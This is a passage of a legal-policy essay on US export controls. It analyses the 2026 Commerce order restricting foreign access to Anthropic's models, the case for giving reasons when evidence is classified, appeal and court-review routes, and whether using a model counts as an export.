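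Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. DW cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick tied lifting the controls to commitments by Anthropic. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on X that he had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

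Other developers could not tell which of these promises the government had required and which Anthropic had volunteered. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on which further partners could have Mythos 5. It apparently still wanted their approval even though it no longer legally needed a license.

### How it differed from earlier letters

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model. Lawyers dispute whether using a model on an American server is an export, and an Anthropic customer has sued over it. Even if such use is an export, the order has little in common with the letter Nvidia received in 2022.

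| | Nvidia, August 2022 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | A100 and H100 chips, and future Nvidia chips of similar performance | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| License needed for | China, including Hong Kong, and Russia | Every foreign country, and foreign persons in the United States |
| Stated concern | Chinese or Russian military use | None beyond the provisions cited |
| Effect on American customers | No license needed | Lost access |
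| What followed | A public rule six weeks later | A private letter lifting the requirement 18 days later |

The government has a reasonable argument for requiring licenses outside China, because section 744.22 covers diversion as well as direct sales, and a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from Toronto as easily as from Beijing. But the same is true of nearly any online product, and if that possibility is enough to justify a license requirement, the words "specific exports" in the rule hardly limit anything.

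Lutnick also chose to apply the order to foreigners inside the United States. Chris McGuire, the former official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed export rule because of the burden on American business. Lutnick made no exception, even for the Anthropic staff who might have had to fix the problem.

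The order also fits a safety purpose badly. If the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could also have misused it, without needing a license. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from using the model and forwarding the answers abroad. The shutdown protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company that checked passports could have complied while leaving the jailbreak available to users in the United States who needed no license.

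Speed is the only one of the usual arguments for letters that applies here. A worldwide ban is not precise, and there was no front company to catch unawares, since Anthropic announced the order that night. Speed could have mattered a great deal if the jailbreak was as bad as Sacks claimed, because nobody can draft a public rule in an evening. McGuire sympathized with officials facing a hard problem but did not know whether it needed fixing within half a day. Once the models were off, however, the emergency was over, and officials had more than two weeks to explain themselves.

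### Whether this is secret law

Critics of government secrecy use the term "secret law" for rules that people cannot read, even though those rules bind them or determine how officials treat them. The Supreme Court used the term in *NLRB v. Sears*, a 1975 case on agency policies, when it described Congress's aversion to secret law as a reason for the Freedom of Information Act. Sometimes the text of a law is public but its official interpretation is secret. From 2006, a US surveillance court accepted that a statute on obtaining "relevant" business records let the government collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of that interpretation only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

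Secret evidence is a different problem from secret rules. Suppose BIS tells an American lens maker that its customer in Dubai is buying for Russian military intelligence, but keeps the source secret. The lens maker may have good grounds to complain that it can't check the accusation, but the rule is published in § 744.22.

Now suppose BIS cites the same section and tells one lens maker that it needs a license to sell its sharpest lens to any foreigner anywhere. BIS has in effect written a new rule for one company, because the published rule contains no limit on sharpness and competitors haven't been told of one.

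One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what a lawyer could predict from the published regulations and every secret fact in the government's file. In the Dubai case, the lawyer could predict that the sale needs a license. The lawyer could have predicted only part of the 2022 letter to Nvidia, because the military risk was a familiar ground for control but the performance threshold was new. BIS published thresholds for everyone six weeks later.

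The lawyer would probably not have predicted the Anthropic order. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of ten countries, and BIS had long advised that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations. To impose a worldwide license requirement for a chatbot, Commerce had to adopt a new interpretation of its powers, which it has not published despite having had months to do so. On this test, the order looks more like secret law than secret evidence.

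Anthropic could read its own letter, and nobody punished it for what it had done before the letter arrived. Fuller's King Rex, by contrast, judged his subjects by a code they had never seen. Governments also often give orders to single companies. A regulator that makes one carmaker recall a car is not making secret law, but it normally acts in public, so other carmakers can check their own designs for the same defect.

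OpenAI and Google could not do that. Hoefer describes two standards officials might have applied. They could restrict a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do, or restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak doesn't justify the order under either standard, because the first would have left Fable 5 unrestricted and the second would have restricted GPT-5.5 as well. Perhaps officials knew something that would explain the difference in treatment, such as who had gained access to Mythos. Without a published explanation, other developers can't tell whether the order was based on an undisclosed fact or an undisclosed rule.

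Officials nevertheless expect those developers to learn from the case. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that BIS could restrict the models of any company that did not follow the path set out in the June executive order, and that the industry now knew this. Following that path is officially voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the same hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

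ECRA authorizes private notices, but it also directs Commerce to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy. Claiming the power to license foreigners' use of an online AI model is surely a change in policy. The word "appropriately" allows Commerce to withhold a working jailbreak or an informant's name, but Commerce could still publish its reading of § 744.22 and describe in general terms which models it might restrict next.

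## Giving reasons when the evidence is classified

Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited legal provisions but gave no facts. Some of the facts may have been classified, but officials can often explain a decision without handing over the evidence. Suppose BIS refuses to let a Singapore data center buy 2,000 H200s because it fears that the chips will end up in China. It could tell the data center:

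- its conclusion, that the sale would be contrary to national security;
- its reason, that the data center's freight company might divert the chips to a party on the Entity List;
- its evidence, such as an intercepted message in which a manager at the freight company discusses an earlier diversion.

Disclosing the intercepted message would expose the source, but giving the reason usually would not, unless very few people knew about the diversion. Giving only the conclusion would expose nothing, but it would be nearly useless to the data center, because BIS could give the same one for any refusal on security grounds.

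### What reasons are for

A data center that knows BIS denied its application because of a freight company can tell BIS that it stopped using that company two years ago. If it still uses the company, it can switch to another and apply again. It can also predict how BIS will treat its next order. If BIS cites only "national security", the data center might spend a year improving its locks without fixing the problem that led to the denial.

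Reasons also help anyone who reviews the decision. A judge who reads only "contrary to national security" can do little except defer to officials. If officials say they are concerned about a particular freight company, the judge can check whether the file contains anything about it.

Giving reasons also has drawbacks. A smuggler that learns its freight company exposed it will hire another. Officials may also give a bland reason that is easy to defend instead of the real one, and an honest applicant will then fix the wrong problem.

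### What BIS tells a refused applicant

Section 750.6 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations requires a notice of intent to deny to give reasons, but makes an exception for national security and foreign policy. The foreign policy exception covers much more than protecting sources, so officials could withhold a reason because it would embarrass a friendly government. The section does not require BIS to tell the applicant that it has withheld something or to provide a summary instead.

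The exception does not cover the list of changes that might lead to approval, so an applicant can sometimes work out the reason from that list. If BIS says it would reconsider the application with a different freight company, the applicant can tell that the original company was the concern. But BIS can also answer that no change would help.

An applicant has 20 days to respond, which is tight for an exporter in California whose records are in Singapore. If the response does not change the decision, the denial becomes final "without further notice", so the applicant may never learn why the rebuttal failed or whether anyone read it.

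### What BIS publishes about listed companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives reasons in public when it adds a foreign party to the Entity List. In October 2025 it listed ten companies in China, including affiliates of Arrow Electronics, a chip distributor based in Colorado, and gave the same reason for all ten. According to its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), countries in the Gulf and Middle East had since 2017 been recovering armed drones operated by Iran's proxies, and the debris contained American electronic parts. BIS had information that the ten companies "facilitated the purchase" of some of those parts, but it did not specify which company had handled which parts, when, or for whom.

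Arrow responded that its units complied fully with US rules. Less than two weeks after the listing, Arrow announced that the units would come off the list, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025). The formal removal followed in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) attributes it to new information about how the companies were related and to promises of better export compliance. Arrow had apparently corrected an error, fixed a fault, or both. But Arrow was also discussing the case directly with the Commerce Department, while a small distributor in Shenzhen might have had only the published paragraph to work from.

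The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can give precise reasons for listing one company and vague reasons for listing another in the same document. *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (September 2025) added two Chinese companies for acquiring, without a license, American chipmaking equipment for two named units of SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker. Those companies could check the claim against their own sales records. The document also added four companies called NetForward because they "pose a risk of circumvention of export controls" and diversion to listed parties. That reason is barely more than a conclusion, and NetForward could not tell from it which customer or shipment had worried BIS.

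There may have been a source to protect in NetForward's case and none in the other. But a vague explanation does not always protect a secret. In April 2024 BIS listed four Chinese companies for acquiring American items to support China's military modernization, and its notice gave no further detail. The same day, a Commerce official told a Senate subcommittee that the companies were involved in providing AI chips to military programs and military intelligence users, the South China Morning Post reported. Since the official could say this in public, BIS could have included it in the notice.

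These notices also show exporters with no connection to the listed party what kind of conduct to look for in their own customers. New notices stopped for a while. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had added no parties since October 2025.

### Silence as a refusal

BIS does not have to give the applicant reasons while an application is pending. If the customer gives up and buys elsewhere, the delay has had the same effect as a refusal, but BIS has not had to explain itself or consider the applicant's response. The rules treat another department's failure to respond as no objection, but they do not treat an application as approved when BIS misses the 90-day limit.

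Zheng's August 2026 survey for the US-China Business Council suggests that this kind of silence is common, at least for sales to China. Two-thirds of the 31 companies surveyed, mostly in technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare, had licenses pending for three months or more. Fifty-seven percent complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers, and some could not reach an officer by phone. Seventy-three percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays. In Michigan Public's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), the council's president, Sean Stein, mentioned cases that had been waiting more than a year.

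The sample is smaller than the percentages suggest. About 21 companies seem to have answered the question on communication, so 57 percent is about 12 of them. The council also speaks for exporters. Even the commentator Imran Khalid, who largely takes their side in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), advises readers to treat the numbers as a complaint and not a neutral audit.

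We also can't tell from the survey how long a hospital in Toronto would wait. CSIS has a little evidence on other markets from its own survey of exporters. The median reported review was 210 days among the twenty firms that named China as a primary market and 135 days among the seven that did not. Seven firms are too few to draw a conclusion from, but their median is still well over 90 days.

CSIS proposes that when BIS holds applications while it decides on a policy, it should tell applicants about the hold and estimate how long it will last. "We are waiting for a decision on chip sales to China" is a good reason for a delay, and giving it exposes no informant. Congress could go further and treat silence after 90 days as a refusal that BIS must explain. But officials who needed another month might then refuse an application they would otherwise have approved. A safer rule would require BIS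 to send a short notice on day 90 stating what stage the application has reached and what kind of problem is delaying it.

### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

American courts have found a compromise for cases in which the government gives its reasons but some of the evidence is secret. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, decided that the purchase threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

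In July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit 2014) that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. The company had given CFIUS evidence, but without knowing what it needed to disprove, and the judges called this opportunity "plainly not enough" (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs 2014). Ralls was entitled to know what the government intended to do, to see the unclassified evidence the government had relied on, and to have a chance to rebut it.

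Ralls had no right to the classified evidence. The court had set the same limit in an earlier case about groups that the State Department designates as terrorist organizations (D.C. Circuit, 2001). Under that ruling, the government may show the judges a classified file in private without ever showing it to the group.

This rule works badly if nearly everything in the file is classified. At the hearing in *Ralls*, Judge Janice Rogers Brown asked what would happen to the company's claim in that case. According to Lawfare, the company's lawyer, Paul Clement, answered that officials could still state the specific facts and legal factors behind the decision, because they might have made a basic mistake that the company could easily correct. The ruling did not require this, so officials can reduce what they must tell a company by classifying more of the file.

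Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, went further in 2012. The Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity, partly on classified evidence. The court held that the Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the file. Al Haramain still lost on this point because the judges thought neither step would have changed the result.

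*Ralls* might not help an applicant who is refused a license. Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) points out that Ralls already owned the wind farm companies, whereas most buyers notify CFIUS before they complete a purchase and so have only a contingent interest. An applicant who has never held a license is in a similar position. An Ohio company that already runs its chips and now needs a license to keep using them would have a stronger case. An export license holder falls in between, because BIS can revoke the license without notice and a court might therefore decide that it was never property.

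The government gave Ralls unclassified documents after the ruling. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms were a threat.

### Kadi and the duty to prove a reason

European judges also ask whether the stated reasons are true. In 2001 the European Union froze the funds of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after the United Nations, at the request of the United States, listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that Kadi had a right to know why. The European Commission, which had seen only the UN's summary of reasons, then sent him that summary, took his comments, and kept the freeze.

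Kadi sued again. According to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial*, a lower EU court thought his chance to comment was superficial, mainly because he had seen none of the evidence. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2013 but disagreed about the reason. It held, in the judgment reprinted by BAILII, that a summary can be enough if it contains "individual, specific and concrete reasons" and officials can support at least one sufficient reason when challenged.

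The judges then tested the UN's allegations one by one. One allegation in the summary was that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists. The judges found this too vague because it did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. Another was that people might have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which Kadi was a major shareholder. The judges accepted this as specific enough, even with the "might", because Kadi knew which bank and what kind of plot to address. He responded with auditors' reports and other documents. The Commission produced no evidence, so the judges rejected that allegation as well.

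The court also considered how old the facts were. Kadi had hired a suspected extremist in 1992. The court thought this might have justified putting him on the sanctions list in 2002, but without more evidence it could not justify keeping him there in 2008. A data center that once used a bad freight company could make the same argument.

Under *Kadi*, officials may sometimes withhold evidence from the affected person, but if they want to rely on it, they cannot cite secrecy to withhold it from the court. The judges decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, they ignore any evidence that officials still won't disclose to the person. If it is, they can have officials give the person a summary, and they must consider whether the evidence is less convincing because the person could not answer it.

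This test is demanding, but Kadi waited almost twelve years to benefit from it, and the UN had already removed him from its list by the time he won. If a dispute over a chip export license lasted that long, the chips would be obsolete well before the ruling. The court also stressed how badly the freeze had disrupted Kadi's life and damaged his reputation, so it might require less of officials who had only refused a company a license.

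### Closed hearings in Britain

In Britain, a special advocate, who is a barrister with security clearance, can challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who can't see it. The judge holds a closed hearing without that person or their own lawyers, where the special advocate can question the evidence and argue that officials could safely disclose more of it. Parliament created this system for deportation cases in 1997 and extended it to civil cases generally in 2013.

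Special advocates can read the whole secret case but can do little to investigate it. After reading the closed material, they generally need the court's permission to communicate with the affected person about the case. If the file describes a meeting between a data center's director and a Chinese officer in Penang, the advocate can't ask the director who was there without that permission. Many special advocates opposed the 2013 extension because they considered the procedure unfair.

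When evidence is classified, officials can still give part of their reasons in a summary, which British lawyers call a gist. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that terrorism suspects whose movements were restricted by control orders must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if officials would rather keep that information secret. But in 2011 the Supreme Court decided that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, and was suing for discrimination, was not automatically entitled to that much information. A company that loses a sale because it was refused an export license might not be either.

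| | What the affected party gets | What officials can withhold | Who can test the secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ralls* | Notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it | All classified evidence, without a summary | At most, a judge reading it alone |
| *Kadi* | Specific reasons, a chance to comment, and the evidence unless security prevents it | Evidence that the court agrees should stay secret | A judge, who may give it less weight |
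| British closed hearing | The open evidence and, in some cases, a gist | The closed evidence | A judge, with a special advocate arguing against it |

### A summary for the refused data center

Suppose BIS had to give the Singapore data center an unclassified summary. It might read like this invented example:

> BIS intends to deny this application because the buyer's freight company may divert the chips to a party on the Entity List. In early 2026 the freight company twice sent AI servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen. One of the buyer's directors, [name], owns a fifth of the freight company. The buyer has not accounted for 64 chips that it bought in 2025. BIS also relied on classified information about dealings between the two companies. It would reconsider if the buyer changed its freight company and let inspectors count its chips.

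BIS might have made any of several mistakes, and the summary would help with only some of them.

| Possible mistake | Could the data center correct it? |
|---|---|
| The shareholder is another person with the same name | Yes, with identity documents |
| The director sold the shares in 2024 | Yes, with the record of the sale |
| The 64 chips went back to the maker for repair | Yes, with serial numbers and receipts |
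| The servers sent to Shenzhen held old chips that needed no license | Only if the freight company shares its records |
| An informant with a grudge invented the dealings | No, because it doesn't know what the informant claimed |
| A translator misread an intercepted message | No, because it can't see the message |
| BIS had another suspicion that it left out | No |

A judge or special advocate with access to the file might catch some of the mistakes that the data center can't. They could ask whether the informant works for a competitor, or have a second translator read the message.

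A more detailed summary would also help, but it might expose the source. If BIS wrote that the director had discussed a diversion at a meeting in Penang on March 3, he might be able to prove that he was in Toronto that day. But if only three people were supposedly at the meeting, he could guess who had reported it. BIS could protect the informant by writing "in early 2026" instead, but then the director couldn't use his alibi.

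A dishonest data center would use the summary too. It could hire a new freight company on paper and keep working with the old one. BIS should therefore also insist on the inspection, since it is harder to fake the presence of the 64 missing chips than to fake a contract.

Someone outside BIS would need to compare the summary with the secret file, because officials with a weak case have a motive to be vague. American criminal courts already make this comparison. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can replace classified evidence with a summary if the judge finds that the defendant will have "substantially the same ability" to make a defense. A licensing law could adopt a looser version of this test, because a refused applicant does not face prison. The Ohio cloud company would seldom need a summary, because it could read the inspector's report on its own building.

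## Appeals and review by courts

A company refused an export license can appeal to the head of BIS, and a foreign company on the Entity List can ask to be removed. Courts have much less power over export licensing decisions than over most other federal decisions.

### Appeals inside the government

Under BIS's *Part 756*, any person "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action may appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice and state precisely why the action should change. The phrase "directly and adversely affected" seems broad enough to cover the Singapore data center as well as its American supplier, though BIS would have sent the notice to the supplier.

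The appellant can ask for an informal hearing, which the under secretary can refuse. The rules of evidence used in court don't apply. The under secretary can consult anyone and consider any information, and nothing in Part 756 requires BIS to show that information to the appellant. The under secretary must issue a written decision, with reasons, within "a reasonable time". Until then the refusal stays in force unless the under secretary suspends it.

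Nobody can use this appeals procedure to challenge a regulation, most penalties or a decision about removal from the Entity List. It also seems useless to an exporter whose application is still pending, because the 45 days to appeal run from a written notice that BIS hasn't sent yet.

The under secretary might not have worked on the original refusal, and a fresh look can catch a mistake. But BIS is still reviewing its own decision, and the under secretary can hand the appeal to another official in the bureau. An appeal of the June 2026 order against Anthropic would have been stranger, because the order came from the under secretary's own superior. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter counted as an administrative action, Anthropic had until July 27 to ask Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler to overrule him.

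A foreign company that wants to leave the Entity List writes to the End-User Review Committee, which has members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. A rule in the Federal Register (2008) made the right to request removal explicit. The same committee decides which companies to list. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it adds a company by majority vote, which means three votes when four departments take part, but removes one only by unanimous vote.

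A department that loses the vote can take the matter to the same higher committees that settle license disputes, and finally to the President. Decisions at those levels don't have to be unanimous, so a department that favors removal can overcome a lone objection by escalating. The company can't escalate the decision. It receives a letter stating the decision and that it is final, but the rules don't require the letter to give reasons.

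BIS uses similar voting rules for validated end-users, foreign buyers that it approves in advance to receive certain goods. *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant that status but only a majority to take it away. Both arrangements favor restriction when officials disagree. That makes sense if wrongly trusting a buyer does far more harm than wrongly refusing one, but the committee is still not independent, because a listed company is asking the same departments that listed it to reverse their decision.

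### The exemption from ordinary court review

A business that loses a dispute with a federal agency can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The judge asks whether the agency followed the right procedure, had enough evidence and explained its decision. The judge can cancel a decision that was "arbitrary" or "capricious".

Section 1762 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts BIS from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exceptions mainly concern penalties, so a company that BIS fines for making a shipment gets more protection than one that BIS forbids from making it.

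Congress carried this exemption over from the 1979 export law. The earlier version appears in the U.S. Code under *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000). The National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted that the 1979 law was the only major export control statute exempt from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Instead of public comment, section 1762 requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain the change. A private letter to one company doesn't amend the EAR, so this duty probably doesn't apply to such letters.

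Companies can still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. ECRA excludes only the APA. Companies can also argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers.

### Changji Esquel and the Hail Mary pass

Changji Esquel runs a textile spinning mill in Xinjiang, China. In 2020 BIS put it on the Entity List for using the forced labor of Muslim minorities, an accusation the company denied. Changji argued that ECRA let Commerce list a company only for the kinds of threat named in one paragraph of the act's policy statement, such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programs. Human rights appear in a different paragraph.

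Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that a company making this kind of claim must show that:

- Congress ruled out review only by implication, not expressly;
- no other procedure exists for reviewing the claim;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

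Changji failed the last test because no provision prohibited listing a company for human rights abuses. ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action" needed to carry out the act, unless the law otherwise prohibits it. Changji's lawyers had relied on standard arguments about how to read statutes, such as that a specific provision limits a general one. The judges said such arguments can settle close cases but can't create a clear prohibition. They also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy. Katsas called the claim "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

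The court's treatment of BIS's own rules matters more for transparency. Those rules require BIS to have "specific and articulable facts" to list a company, and Changji argued that BIS had given none. The judges doubted that an agency could ever act *ultra vires* by breaking its own regulations. Even if it could, they would not examine the facts or the explanation, because that would amount to the review Congress had ruled out.

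This was a ruling on a preliminary injunction in an Entity List case, but its reasoning also fits license applications, since the exemption covers nearly everything BIS does under ECRA. BIS promises to give refused applicants specific reasons and, in its January 2026 chip rule, to review applications case by case. If BIS broke either promise, an applicant might have no way to enforce it. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges should stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes doesn't help much, because the Court based it on the APA.

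The APA applies to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so a case about that list gives an idea of what exporters are missing. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, challenged its January 2025 listing. The Pentagon had given DJI a report but had blacked out every word under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". A trial judge upheld the listing without reading the secret version, relying on facts from other parts of the report.

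In August 2026 the appeals court reversed that part of the decision. Judge Garcia (2026) explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that a court can't supply reasons the agency might not have had. The trial judge may now read the secret section and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

DJI lost its other arguments. The judges accepted a news article as sufficient evidence that the company was receiving Chinese state support. They did not make the Pentagon explain why it had left out Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI considered comparable. They also found that DJI had no constitutional right to advance notice, because it still led its market and so had not lost its business. Review under the APA can evidently be very deferential. But somebody outside the Pentagon will now have to find the actual reason for the listing, whereas under *Changji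 Esquel* a judge may never look for one.

### Whether using a model is an export

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23, 2026, eleven days after the Anthropic order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

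MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said the government had exceeded ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which underlies most US sanctions.

The suit raised the question of whether someone who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. BIS treats the release of technology to a foreigner as an export. But the Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its source code or its weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

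The government could reply that answers can reveal the technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that giving a foreigner object code in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though programmers can, with effort, work backward from it to source code. The distillation argument seems stronger for a customer sending millions of prompts than for a Toronto hospital sending a few hundred.

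Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That could cover instructions for making a missile part but not a summary of a lease. In his letter, Lutnick named whole models and didn't mention their answers.

Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", a category that IEEPA protects from government restriction. Lutnick had cited ECRA, which contains no such protection, so the argument would help Legion only if the order depended on IEEPA. The closest equivalent in the export regulations is an exemption for published software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay presents it as a plausible defense for Anthropic, but it's an awkward one because Anthropic had never published the weights and only selected partners could use Mythos 5.

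Another possible argument is the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to limit federal climate rules for power plants. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the doctrine to require new legislation before an agency can license AI models. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), which is some evidence that Congress thought BIS lacked that power. But the judges in *Changji Esquel* gave no weight to a similar bill that had not become law.

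It is also unclear how the doctrine would work in an *ultra vires* case, because it resolves doubts against the agency, while the test in *Changji Esquel* resolves them in the agency's favor. Legion could have been right about the meaning of "export" and still lost, because an ordinary mistake in reading a statute isn't enough to win such a case. A better argument might have been that Lutnick relied on ECRA's emerging-technology section without the interagency process and public comment it requires, since that requirement is at least a specific command. Commerce could have answered that the military-intelligence rule was enough on its own.

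Legion was also in a weaker position than Anthropic because Lutnick had addressed the order to Anthropic. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before officials stopped funding their nursing home, because the harm to them was indirect. Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working with it. A developer that needs officials' goodwill may be the least willing to sue, even if it has the best legal claim.

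### When the restriction ends first

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion then dropped its suit, so the court never decided whether access to a model is an export. One of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

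Legion would have had trouble continuing the case anyway. Federal courts dismiss a case as moot when a ruling could no longer give the plaintiff anything, and there was no order left to cancel once Fable was back online.

U.S. Ordnance, an arms manufacturer, sued the State Department, which licenses weapons exports, and sought a ruling that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) covered refusals of those licenses. While the company's appeal was pending, the department ended its policy of refusing the company's applications. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's decision without resolving the APA question, so the next arms exporter had to litigate it from the start.

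Courts sometimes hear a challenge to a restriction that has already ended. If the government ended it voluntarily, the government must normally show that the restriction isn't reasonably likely to return. A court can also hear a case about something too brief to litigate if the same plaintiff can reasonably expect it to happen again. Similar reasoning helped DJI in its appeal over the Pentagon's January 2025 list. The Pentagon published a new list in June 2026 while the appeal was pending, but Garcia found that the older listing might still be harming DJI's reputation and that the Pentagon might repeat the conduct DJI was challenging.

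Legion could have pointed to Kessler's statement to Congress in July that BIS could restrict other companies' models. The government could have answered that Anthropic had fixed the problem and that a repeat involving Legion was speculation. U.S. Ordnance lost on a similar point because it couldn't show that the department was likely to repeat what it had done.

If officials lift each short emergency order within three weeks, legal challenges may become moot before a court rules on whether any of the orders was lawful, and officials could still issue another. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing claims against the federal government for nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar. The government is immune from most such claims unless Congress consents to them. In 2021 the Supreme Court let a former student continue suing a Georgia college for restricting his religious speech,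 even though the college had since changed its policy, because he had asked for nominal damages.

### Freedman v. Maryland and licensing speech

The Constitution offers a way around ECRA's exemption if the government is licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore theater owner was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still overturned the conviction because the system could suppress a film for too long before a judge reviewed it. The Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected, and any restraint before then had to be brief. Related cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a license just because they dislike the speaker.

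Export licensing would fare badly by these standards:

| Safeguard | Ordinary license application | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Published, but often discretionary | A presumption of denial written for military intelligence |
| Prompt decision | 90 days, with pauses and no automatic approval | Immediate restriction with no end date |
| Prompt court review | None under the APA | None under the APA |
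| Government must justify the restraint | A refused applicant must explain why BIS was wrong | Anthropic had to apply for permission |

In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel applied *Freedman* to Commerce's export licensing. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a license to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, online. The panel ruled for him 2–1. The majority found that officials had too much discretion and that applicants had neither firm deadlines nor adequate court review. The full court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its encryption rules.

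Other courts have agreed that source code can be speech, while allowing the government to regulate what the code does. Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* narrowly, as protecting code that one researcher uses to explain an idea to another. On that view, a published training algorithm is probably speech, because engineers can discuss it line by line. Model weights probably aren't, because people don't discuss trillions of weights individually, and the weights instruct a machine, much as object code does.

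This counterargument is strong when applied to weights, though people also express ideas in forms that nobody reads line by line, such as a recording stored as a digital file. The answers that users receive are a different case, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a model to produce. American readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it.

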